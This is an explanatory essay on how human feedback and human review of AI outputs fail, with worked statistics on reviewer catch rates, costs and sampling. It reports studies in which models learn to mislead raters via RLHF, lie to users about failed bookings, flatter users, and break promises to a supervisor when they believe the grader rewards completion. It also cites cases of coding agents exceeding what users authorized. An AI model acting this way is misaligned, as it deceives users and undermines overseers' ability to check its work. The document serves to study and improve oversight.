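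These results are weaker than they appear. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the model saw only a short excerpt of each story during training. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the excerpts didn't contain enough information to settle the question. The reward model saw none of the story. Training can reward little except a persuasive argument if the model can't find the answer and the reward model can't check it.

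Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general preferences, this time giving both models the full story. They also used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign of reward hacking. When they cut the stories short again, accuracy fell to near chance but the reward hacking did not return, so missing text doesn't fully explain the original result. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or the programming experiment, in which about a third of the problems had also been cut short.

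Wen and colleagues reply in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that many developers have to shorten texts, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters with no time to check a long document. Such raters exist, and someone comparing refund drafts without access to the booking is in much the same position. But the original paper presented its setup as standard RLHF, and the evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that training on approval can teach a model to persuade when the judge has no good way of checking the answer. It doesn't show that RLHF usually does this when both the model and the judge have the information they need.

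### Why filters and tests can miss the problem

Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on users' feedback can reward a model for misleading them. Carroll also co-led the study in which Williams and colleagues trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Those models learned to lie about failed bookings and to encourage harmful behavior in gullible users. The researchers then tried two ways of preventing this.

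Researchers tried to reduce harmful advice to simulated therapy users by mixing ordinary safety data into the training. This had little effect, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the data. It also raised the model's scores on standard tests, which made the model look safer than it was.

In one study, GPT-4o mini removed conversations it classified as harmful before the model trained on them. This often helped, and it stopped the model from lying about bookings. But the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the filter was worse at detecting.

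Standard tests often showed no increase in sycophancy after training, even when all the simulated users gave exploitable feedback. When only 2% of the users did, the differences in scores disappeared. The harmful behavior depended on cues about the user that general test prompts probably don't contain. A sycophancy test like the one OpenAI promised could therefore miss a model that flatters only certain users, though it should catch one that flatters everyone.

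Paid raters are harder to manipulate individually than users because a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer. It can learn only tricks that work on raters in general, while a user's messages may reveal exactly what that user wants to hear. The largest model in these experiments had 27 billion weights, so the effect on larger models is unknown.

### Models that follow the grader

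A model may also behave well in a test because it expects the grader to reward good behavior. A model that tries to help its users and one that tries to get a high score will act the same way as long as helping users earns the high score. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues separated these two motives by changing what models believed about their grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026).

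Researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that OpenAI's automatic grader rewards finishing a task at any cost, while the company's leaders want honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete its task. If the model cares only about what its developers want, the copy that believes they value honesty should keep its promise more often. If it is mainly trying to please the grader, the other copy should.

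The researchers tested an early and a late checkpoint, or saved version, of OpenAI's o3 from a training run focused on capabilities.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The effect of beliefs about the grader grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late checkpoint had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents, so the change in its behavior came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. The pattern was similar in a second task, which tempted the model to falsify reports. The researchers also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average, the grader's influence over these choices grew during training, but the increase was clear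 on only two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the others.

These checkpoints had no safety training, and the grader in the documents was a program that scores code. So the experiment doesn't show that training on human approval has the same effect, or that the released o3 behaves this way. It does show a problem with judging a model by its test scores, since a model that passes an honesty test may be honest only when it thinks the grader is checking for honesty.

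### Whether later feedback would help

In its first account, OpenAI blamed short-term feedback, which suggests that later feedback would be better. The best support for this is the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, in which people made much better decisions with the assistant trained on ratings given after a purchase. In simulations, the method also made advice more useful across three kinds of consultation while keeping satisfaction high. It works because customers eventually learn whether the product suited them.

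Long-term satisfaction doesn't show that advice was good, because a user can be satisfied for weeks without learning that it was poor. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 people. Some talked about personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model, and others used no AI. People consistently rated the sycophantic model as more helpful and felt more understood by it. That feeling grew stronger over the three weeks. A company that waited three weeks and then asked users which model they found most helpful would probably still choose the sycophantic one.

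People who used the sycophantic model were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three models, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to.

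Three weeks may be too short. In the British study of models that sought a relationship with the user, most of the models' extra appeal disappeared after a month, so a longer test might catch some kinds of flattery. But rewarding a model for results over a longer period gives it more opportunity to influence the person who will rate it. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps of a conversation, but the training was too unstable to show whether manipulation would get worse.

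Later feedback is therefore most useful when it adds information about whether the answer was right. Where it doesn't, a company could use a threshold like the one Meta's researchers suggested for hearts. If approval counted only for answers that score at least 0.8 on the primary reward, the flattering answer in the earlier example would stay at 0.6 and score below the honest one, however heavily approval was weighted. But this works only if the primary reward distinguishes the two answers. If it was trained on ratings from people who never saw the guest's booking, it may score the false promise of a full refund above 0.8 too.

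## Do reviewers catch the mistakes in front of them?

A reviewer can open the booking that a rater never sees, but this helps only if the reviewer looks at it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms of it in settings such as aviation: people overlook problems that the system doesn't flag, and they follow its advice when it is wrong.

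In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested whether 20 primary care physicians would catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. Each physician reviewed drafts for 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one fixed all four. Yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

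Some physicians edited a faulty draft and still left the error in. Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to fix each error, while 35–45% of the faulty drafts went out unedited. If that range also describes individual drafts, at least four physicians changed each one without fixing the error. A company that trains on edits would count those changes as corrections. Doctors also often edit for reasons other than fixing errors. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) report that when nine ophthalmologists answered questions about cataract surgery, much of their editing adapted generic drafts to local practice and patients' expectations.

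### Why review weakens as the model improves

Errors become rarer as a model improves. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) cites a well-established finding that people who monitor for a signal are more likely to miss it as it gets rarer and as the watch gets longer. A support worker who reviews 50 drafts a day will see five mistakes if 10% of drafts are wrong, but only one every two days if 1% are, and at that rate skipping a check will rarely let a mistake through.

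Review can work well when errors are common. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites evidence that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. With errors that common, clinicians had good reason to read the notes closely. Omissions may still be particularly hard to catch, because the reader has to notice something that isn't there.

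The remaining errors also tend to be harder to see. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 online workers check emissions figures from company reports. The workers believed an AI had extracted the figures, though the researchers had chosen them. They corrected 82% of the figures with mistakes such as swapped digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They corrected only 31% when they had to apply the definitions on the screen to spot the error.

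Suppose a model makes 50 digit errors and 50 rule errors in 1,000 drafts. At those catch rates, reviewers would catch about 57% of the errors. If the next version makes 5 digit errors and 25 rule errors, they would catch only about 40%, even if they worked just as carefully.

Beck and colleagues also tested whether a good first impression makes people careless. They made the first three suggestions either all correct or all wrong, and found no meaningful difference in how people handled the next seven. But ten tasks in one sitting may be too few for complacency to develop. Existing attitudes mattered more, since workers who viewed AI favorably let more errors through.

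Reviewers may also lose the skill they need. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument about industrial automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when it fails. The argument is plausible for a support worker who no longer writes replies, but much of the evidence comes from other kinds of automation and from people's own reports.

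### Approval prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users for approval before editing files or running commands on their computers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says these requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, and a careful person would approve them too, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. To measure how well people review, Anthropic needed commands it knew were dangerous.

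Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not which behavior the study measured. Each faced one clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic also tested auto mode, which uses a model to block risky actions, on the same commands.

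| | Tester stopped the command | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The testers stopped 143 commands (13.6%), and auto mode stopped 937 (89%). The testers caught only six (5%) of the commands that auto mode allowed, so adding their review would have helped little with the cases that were hardest for auto mode.

Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue. However, each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it assigned the timing at random, and testers who approved everything quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts.

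Anthropic has a clear interest in the result. It published the test on a page announcing that auto mode would become the default for most plans, where it also promotes auto mode as a way to leave its models working for hours. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, and the page doesn't give the number of safe commands auto mode blocked in this test. The gap could therefore be quite different for an engineer working on a live database. But the testers performed so poorly that these doubts probably don't change the main conclusion that routine approval is a weak safeguard.

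Data from real use supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, and a model graded the harm.

Anthropic was more cautious about the classifier, the model that decides what to block, in its earlier article. The version described there missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorized. An employee had refused some of the 52 actions, so the set included dangers a person had caught. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

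### Plans and single steps

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

A plan describes the work in terms the user can compare with their request, but to judge a command, the user has to know what it will do to the system. Plans also come before the work begins, when changing course is easy, while permission prompts interrupt work in progress dozens or hundreds of times a day. A user can reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure errors caught. Anthropic doesn't report a test with dangerous plans.

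These differences suggest asking people for fewer and larger decisions. Mitchell and colleagues recommend batch review, in which the agent completes a logical unit of work and then presents all the changes together. They also warn that developers tend to treat a plan as a faithful guide to what the agent will do. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches", and it tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only local ones. A plan with the same wording would look harmless, so dangerous steps still need a separate check.

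### High confidence in missed errors

Reviewers can also put in real effort and still be wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks to do with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the automatic checks. The instructions stated that these checks covered only basic functionality.

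Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. For 79% of the defects they missed, they rated their confidence in the final code at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers how sure they are would miss most of the bad approvals.

Seeing the agent fail didn't make people better at finding hidden defects overall. Participants fixed 39% of the defects that came before a task in which the code visibly failed and 40% of those that came after. Seeing the failure may have helped briefly, since they fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after it, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

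Doing more research doesn't necessarily help reviewers catch mistakes either. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments on people judging answers in fields they didn't know well: contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. Participants knew the model was usually but not always right. It was right on 75% of the questions, each of which had two possible answers.

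In the first study, 192 people estimated which answer was correct, questioned GPT-3.5 about it and then revised their estimates. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, still below the model's 75%. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. Reading these arguments didn't improve accuracy overall, but it helped when the model was wrong. Participants overcame the model's wrong answer in 72 cases, but in 20 of these the model had given the correct answer during the conversation.

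The second study gave people more time and better tools. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each one, they recorded a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of research questions from GPT-4 to help them check its answer.

The group with the list scored 73% and the group without it 74%. Someone who accepted every answer without reading it would have scored 75%. On average, participants became more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened in a second wave of participants, who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

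Recchia and colleagues suggest that people grew more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims. A wrong legal answer can contain several true statements about the law, and confirming each one makes the conclusion seem more credible. Ten people who did the same research without seeing an AI answer scored 73%, and two of them outscored all 106 participants in the main study. With only ten people, these results could easily be due to chance.

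These were hard questions for non-experts, and both models are now old. A support worker can settle the refund question in a minute by reading the booking. The studies more closely resemble work where the reviewer has no such record to check, and a newer model's wrong answers will probably be more convincing in that work.

### What missed errors do to training

Suppose a support model writes 1,000 drafts and 100 are wrong. A reviewer who catches errors at the same rate as Anthropic's testers will correct 14 and approve the other 86. If the reviewer also approves all 900 good drafts, 8.7% of the 986 approved drafts will be wrong, compared with 10% without review.

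More generally, if a share *e* of drafts is wrong and the reviewer catches a share *c* of those, then

$$\text{share of approved drafts that are wrong} = \frac{e(1-c)}{1-ec}$$

The table applies the catch rates from three experiments to the same 1,000 drafts. The tasks differed greatly, so the table shows only how much the catch rate matters.

| Catch rate taken from | Errors caught | Errors approved | Share of approved drafts that are wrong |
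|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code testers | 14 | 86 | 8.7% |
| Physicians | 33 | 67 | 6.9% |
| Programmers | 39 | 61 | 6.3% |

If the company trains on approved drafts as good examples, it teaches the model the errors that reviewers missed. This is especially harmful when the model being trained is better than the one that wrote the drafts. Suppose all 100 errors were promises of a full refund on bookings that qualified for only half, and the old model handled another 100 such bookings correctly. After the 14 corrections, 86 of the 200 stored replies give the wrong amount. A new model that would otherwise have made this mistake 10% of the time could learn from them to make it 43% of the time.

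Using approval as a reward can do more damage. Reviewers approve the false promise 86% of the time. If they approve correct replies only 80% of the time, rejecting the rest for sounding blunt, training favors the false promise.

The company may not see this in its own figures. Suppose reviewers tire and their catch rate drops from 17% to 5%, the early and late figures from Anthropic's test. With 100 errors in every 1,000 drafts, corrections would fall from 17 to 5 even though the model hadn't changed. If errors doubled to 200, the company would see 10 corrections, still fewer than the original 17, and might conclude that the model had improved.

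Mitchell and colleagues describe how this could become a cycle. Tired reviewers approve fluent, confident summaries without reading them closely, training makes the model produce more of them, and later reviewers find less reason to check. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possible risk and don't measure it. But training experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Williams and colleagues showed that a model can learn to exploit what its judges fail to notice.

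### Making approvals more reliable

A company can estimate how many errors its reviewers miss by planting known errors in the drafts. If reviewers catch 7 of 50 planted errors, their estimated catch rate is 14%. If they also correct 14 real errors, the drafts contained an estimated 100. This estimate is rough, because 7 out of 50 is consistent with a true catch rate of about 7% to 26%, which would put the number of real errors between about 54 and 200. It is still much more informative than the 14 corrections alone.

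Planted errors must resemble real ones. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, reviewers caught 82% of swapped digits but missed most of the rule errors, so a company that planted only swapped digits would have overestimated its reviewers. The company also has to remove any planted errors its reviewers miss before those errors reach a customer. Telling reviewers what they missed may help them improve. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results halfway through, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may explain some of the increase.

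Another remedy is to have reviewers reach their own answer before they see the draft. For example, a support worker would look up the booking and enter the refund due before reading the drafted reply. In the confirmation-bias experiments, however, participants recorded an estimate first and still moved toward the model's wrong answers. Their first estimates were little better than guesses, so they had little reason to stick to them. The method should work better when the reviewer can find a definite answer, as with the refund.

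Reviewers' accuracy also depends on what they see besides the draft. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had online raters check facts in answers from Gemini, Google's language model, in cases where an AI checker was unsure. The raters got different kinds of AI help. Seeing the checker's verdict and reasoning made them less accurate than unaided raters when the verdict was wrong. Seeing only search results and quotations raised accuracy from 71% to 79% when the AI was right, and did not detectably lower it when the AI was wrong. That benefit disappeared in a later round with more experienced raters, and showing those raters the verdict, reasoning and confidence together made them less accurate overall. For a refund, this favors showing the reviewer the booking terms without the model's argument for its answer.

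A second reviewer who judges the case without seeing the first verdict can catch some of the remaining errors. If two reviewers each catch 14% of errors independently, together they catch 26%. Jain and colleagues found that individual raters working without AI were right 75.1% of the time, while a majority vote among several was right 80.6%. But reviewers who read the same persuasive draft may make the same mistake. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between such reviewers can overstate the quality of their work, so ideally the second reviewer should not see the draft either.

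Reviewers are also more useful when the cases they receive contain more errors. Jain and colleagues ran their AI checker up to 50 times on each sentence and measured how often it gave the same verdict. The 15% of sentences with the least consistent verdicts contained nearly half of its errors. On those sentences, a majority vote of unaided people was right 71% of the time, against 61% for the AI. Sending people only such cases would make errors common enough to be worth looking for, but it would miss the errors the AI makes consistently.

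Finally, a company can record whether reviewers checked a draft before approving it. Suppose the reviewer in the earlier example opened the booking for 150 of the 1,000 drafts. Fifteen of those drafts were wrong, and the reviewer caught 13. Of the other 850, 85 were wrong, and the reviewer caught only 1.

| | Approved | Wrong among them | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the booking | 137 | 2 | 1.5% |
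| Didn't open it | 849 | 84 | 9.9% |

The numbers are invented, but they show why a single "approved" label loses useful information. The company could train only on the 137 checked approvals. It would need to choose some cases at random for checking, because reviewers may otherwise open bookings only when a draft looks suspicious, which would leave few ordinary cases in the training data.

The record should show what the reviewer checked, not just that they were active. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, but some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. Successful participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing, so counting keystrokes could make careful reading look like inactivity. The workers checking emissions figures spent the same time per item,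 on average, whether their judgments were right or wrong.

Mitchell and colleagues point out that such records are a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to score well on them. A support worker whose performance review depends on opening bookings can open every booking without reading it. Planted errors help here too, because they show whether reviewers who opened the booking caught more mistakes.

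## What does human feedback cost, and how much of the traffic does it reach?

Planted errors and second reviewers take paid time, so a company can use them on only a small part of what its model writes. The size of that part depends largely on the price of a judgment, which ranges from a tenth of a cent to more than $15.

### The price of a judgment

The cheapest human labels are answers to a simple question about a short text. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), having people label 5,000 TikTok comments for hate speech cost $416, or 8.3 cents each. At £9 an hour, that pays for at most 25 seconds per comment. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), crowd workers marked the opinions a text expressed about particular features of its subject. Labels from three people cost £0.41 per text, and each batch took at most two days.

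Judging a chatbot's answer takes longer, and companies usually pay for it by the hour. Fraizer (2025), in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*, reports that general raters at GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, start at $16 an hour. At that rate, five minutes of rating costs $1.33, before the contractor adds its own charges.

Experts cost far more, but advertised rates vary too much to be a good guide to quality. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares job advertisements open to US residents. On December 4, 2026, the median rate for work in law, medicine and finance was $300 an hour on one platform and $24 on another. Top rates reach $400 an hour for lawyers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), and $500 for oncologists, according to *Metric Match* (2026). For *JudgmentBench* (2026), 51 lawyers made 3,069 judgments of legal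 work, worth an estimated $48,500 of their time, or about $16 per judgment.

GPT-5.2 labeled the TikTok comments for about a tenth of a cent each. A stronger model reading a longer prompt can cost 36 cents, not much less than a crowd worker. Writing a model grader's rules also costs money. A feature on the Chinese news site Ifeng, *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), follows Katya, a writer who took work with the data company Mercor. For each task, she spent several hours writing a sample question, an ideal answer and a detailed list of criteria. At $45 an hour, the rate that first attracted her, three hours would cost $135, or 13.5 cents per answer if the criteria were used to grade a thousand answers.

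Corrections that people make as part of their job add little cost by themselves, but Airbnb's extra labels took about six minutes per case, which comes to roughly $2.40 at an assumed wage of $25 an hour.

| Kind of feedback | Rough cost per judgment | Delay | Replies it can reach | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General raters | 8 cents for a short label, over $1 for a chatbot answer | Days to weeks | As many as the company pays for | The user's purpose and records |
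| Experts | About $16 | Weeks | Very few | Most subjects and languages |
| Corrections at work | Little for the edit, about $2.40 with full labels | Minutes for the reply, weeks for training | Every draft a person handles | Replies the model sends by itself |
| User signals | Almost nothing | Seconds to weeks | From 0.1% to nearly all, depending on the product | People who don't react, or who leave |
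| Model graders | 0.1 to 36 cents, plus the rules | Minutes to hours | All of them | Facts missing from the conversation |

### Time limits and pay

General rating is cheap partly because raters get so little time. GlobalLogic employed about 1,800 people to rate, label and train Google's AI products in early 2025 (Eidelson, 2025, *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges*). Particle News' summary of a Wired investigation, *GlobalLogic cuts over 200 AI raters on Google projects*, mentions timers of about five minutes per task. An earlier Bloomberg report, quoted by OSNews, found deadlines as short as three minutes. Those raters had no specific expertise, yet they judged answers on subjects such as medication doses and state laws.

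A reviewer with three minutes can tell whether an answer about a drug dose is clear and polite, but will struggle to check the dose. The freelancers in the confirmation-bias experiments didn't do better than the model they were checking, even with 20 minutes per question. Hurried raters will therefore probably reward answers that read well.

Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise* also draws on Wired. It reports that GlobalLogic dismissed more than 200 raters in 2025, and that workers hired through outside agencies earned $18–22 an hour for work that had paid earlier staff $28–32. Workers accuse the company of retaliating against people who tried to organize. Google says GlobalLogic's parent company, Hitachi, is responsible for the workers' conditions.

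A wider survey suggests that such conditions are common. In 2025, AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* surveyed 160 data workers in the United States, whose median pay was $15 an hour. More than half of those given time estimates for their tasks said the estimates were often too short to do the work accurately. About 87% regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for, and only 14% were completely clear on the standards they had to meet to keep their jobs. A union helped run the survey and recruited people through social media and workers' networks, so unhappy workers were probably more likely to answer. Nobody checked the quality of the respondents' labels.

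The survey can't show how many bad labels result from low pay, but a company could find out by giving the same 200 answers to raters with three minutes and raters with fifteen, then comparing both sets of labels with an expert's. Higher pay may matter less than the kind of training Bing's best crowd workers had, but that training is wasted if the raters soon leave. Mercor's client canceled Katya's first project without warning, within days of her starting.

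Several cheap labels can partly replace one good one. If three independent raters are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 78% of the time. But all three may approve the false refund promise if none of them can open the booking.

### Forty reviewers and 100,000 replies

Suppose a support model sends 100,000 replies a day without waiting for approval. Forty reviewers who each handle 11 cases a day, the workload in Airbnb's pilot, would see 440 of those replies, or 0.44%.

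Suppose that one reply in 10,000 has a particular fault, such as promising a full refund on a booking that allows half. Ten customers a day receive that promise. If the company assigns cases to reviewers at random, they will see one of these replies every 23 days on average, and about 230 customers will have received the promise by then. Reviewers who miss two thirds of errors, as the physicians did, would take about 68 days to catch one. The company would need about 900 reviewers to see an average of one faulty reply a day.

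User feedback can be just as sparse. If users react to one message in a thousand, as with Meta's hearts, ten faulty replies a day will draw one reaction every 100 days on average. Complaints may be more common than hearts, but a guest who believes the promise has no reason to complain yet.

Having a model grade all 100,000 replies would cost between about $100 and $36,000 a day, depending on the model's price. Paying people to spend five minutes on each reply would cost $133,000 in wages, while having them review a random sample of 300 would cost $400. The obvious arrangement is to have a cheap model grade every reply and people check a sample, plus any replies the model flags.

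Reviewers may also have little in common with the users. For her second project, Katya judged how well a chatbot had followed instructions and whether its tone was right. Many of the conversations seemed to come from people in Malaysia and Vietnam who were practicing their English.

### Targeted review and its bias

A company can find more errors with the same reviewers by sending them replies that are more likely to be wrong or would do more harm if they were. Common reasons to flag a reply are low confidence, a complaint or high stakes, such as a large refund.

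Suppose the company flags 15,000 of its 100,000 daily replies, and these contain half the faulty ones. Inconsistent verdicts worked about this well as a flag for Jain and colleagues. How long it takes before a reviewer first sees the refund fault then depends on how the company divides its 440 reviews and whether the flags pick up that fault.

| How the company uses 440 reviews a day | Wait if flags pick up half the faulty replies | Wait if flags pick up none |
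|---|---|---|
| All at random | 23 days | 23 days |
| All on flagged replies | 7 days | Forever |
| 240 flagged, 200 from the rest | 11 days | 43 days |

The mixed plan gives up some speed to keep a chance of finding faults that the flags miss.

Targeting also distorts the measured error rate. Suppose 1% of all replies contain some error, and half of those errors are in the flagged replies. On a typical day, reviewers following the mixed plan find eight errors among the 240 flagged replies and one among the 200 other replies they review. That is nine errors in 440 replies, or about 2%, which is twice the true rate.

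The correction is to count each reviewed reply for all the replies it represents. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is the chance that the company's sampling rule would pick reply *i*, and *e<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the reviewer finds an error and 0 otherwise, the estimated number of errors in all the traffic is

$$\hat{E} = \sum_{i} \frac{e_i}{p_i}$$

Each reviewed flagged reply represents 62.5 replies (15,000 ÷ 240), and each reviewed unflagged reply represents 425 (85,000 ÷ 200). The estimate is 8 × 62.5 + 1 × 425 = 925 errors, or 0.9%, close to the true rate of 1%. It is unreliable for a single day, because on about three days in ten the 200 unflagged replies will contain no errors and the estimate will drop to around 0.5%. Combining several weeks of reviews makes the estimate much steadier.

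The same bias affects training. Flagged replies are 15% of the traffic but 55% of the reviewed cases, so a model trained on all reviewed cases equally would get a far higher share of disputes in training than in use. It might also learn to pass simple questions to a person. Weighting the training loss by 1/*p<sub>i</sub>* restores the balance. With the weights scaled to average 1, each flagged case counts as 0.275 of an example and each of the others as 1.87.

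A company may reasonably want difficult cases to count for more in training, since mistakes there do more harm. But it still needs a random sample to measure how the model performs overall, and it has to know each *p<sub>i</sub>*, which it won't if reviewers pick their own cases. Weighting also can't account for errors that reviewers missed in the cases they checked.

### How many clean checks are enough

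Random checks also help a company decide when it can review less. If a share *e* of replies is wrong, the chance that *n* random checks find nothing is (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still plausible after *n* clean checks, at 95% confidence:

$$e_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If reviewers find no errors in 300 random cases, the error rate is probably below 1%. If they find one, the rate is probably below about 1.6%.

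This assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they catch only a third, 300 clean checks are compatible with an error rate of up to 3%.

| Clean random checks | Limit if reviewers catch every error | Limit if they catch a third | Time for 40 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 9% | Under a day |
| 300 | 1% | 3% | Under a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 7 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.03% | 68 days |

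The result applies only to the model version that people checked and the kinds of cases in the sample. A company that releases a new version every five hours, as Cursor can, would not finish the larger audits by hand before the next release.

Whether 1% is low enough depends on what an error costs. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works this out for someone checking a draft that has a probability *q* of containing an error. If finding an error takes κ minutes on average, the chance that it is still there unnoticed after *V* minutes of checking is *q* × *e*<sup>−*V*/κ</sup>, where *e* is now the base of natural logarithms. An error costs *R* minutes to fix now or *c* minutes if it gets out. Another minute of checking pays for itself only while

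$$\frac{q\,e^{-V/\kappa}}{\kappa}\,(c - R) > 1$$

The reviewer should therefore stop once the chance of a remaining error falls to κ/(*c* − *R*). In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes (κ), fixing it takes 10 (*R*), and missing it loses 600 (*c*). The threshold is then 0.85%, and a company would need 352 clean checks before it could justify skipping review. If a missed error lost only 60 minutes, the threshold would be 10% and 29 clean checks would be enough.

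A better model may therefore not reduce the errors that get through. If a missed error is counted as 600 minutes lost, a reviewer should spend about 18 minutes on a draft with a 30% chance of being wrong and 12 minutes on one with a 10% chance, stopping in both cases when the chance that an error remains is 0.85%. The better model saves the reviewer time, but errors become rarer only when it is good enough to need no checking. The exact figures depend on how people search for errors, and real reviewers don't calculate like this.

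### Reviewers who trust the drafts too much

The same calculation shows how much time misplaced trust wastes. A reviewer who thinks 3% of drafts are wrong when the true figure is 30% will stop after 6 minutes instead of 18 and let through ten times as many errors. The reviewer saves about 12 minutes per draft, but the total loss is 33.5 minutes per draft once someone has dealt with the extra errors.

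Lijo tested this idea using AI models as reviewers instead of people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short financial briefs, each containing nine figures taken from company filings. Lijo had planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs. The model could look up one line of a filing at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so checking all nine figures saved time overall if more than 4.5% of the briefs contained an error.

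| What the reviewer learned about drafts with a 30% error rate | Reviews with no lookups | Briefs sent out with a wrong figure |
|---|---|---|
| The true rate, 30% | 0 of 40 | 0% |
| A false rate, 3% | 29 of 40 | 22.5% |

Reviewers given the false rate looked up about seven fewer figures on average. They corrected the figure whenever they looked at a line that exposed the mistake, so the errors they missed all came from reviews that never looked at such a line. Telling reviewers to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, they called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

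A rate of 3% is below the 4.5% at which checking became worthwhile, so a reviewer that relied on that figure and followed its instructions would check nothing. The experiment is good evidence that a company can stop a model reviewer from checking by giving it an outdated error rate. It is weak evidence about people, who get tired and aren't shown prices. For people, Lijo cites a study of consultants on a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Those who used the model were faster, but only 60–71% of them got the right answer, compared with 84.5% of those who didn't use it. They may have trusted the model too much, or the stakes may have been too low for them to bother checking.

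### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah is testing a gradual reduction in physician review with real patients. In October 2026, Nolla Health launched a one-year pilot in which its AI issues initial prescriptions for topical acne treatments. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterward for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

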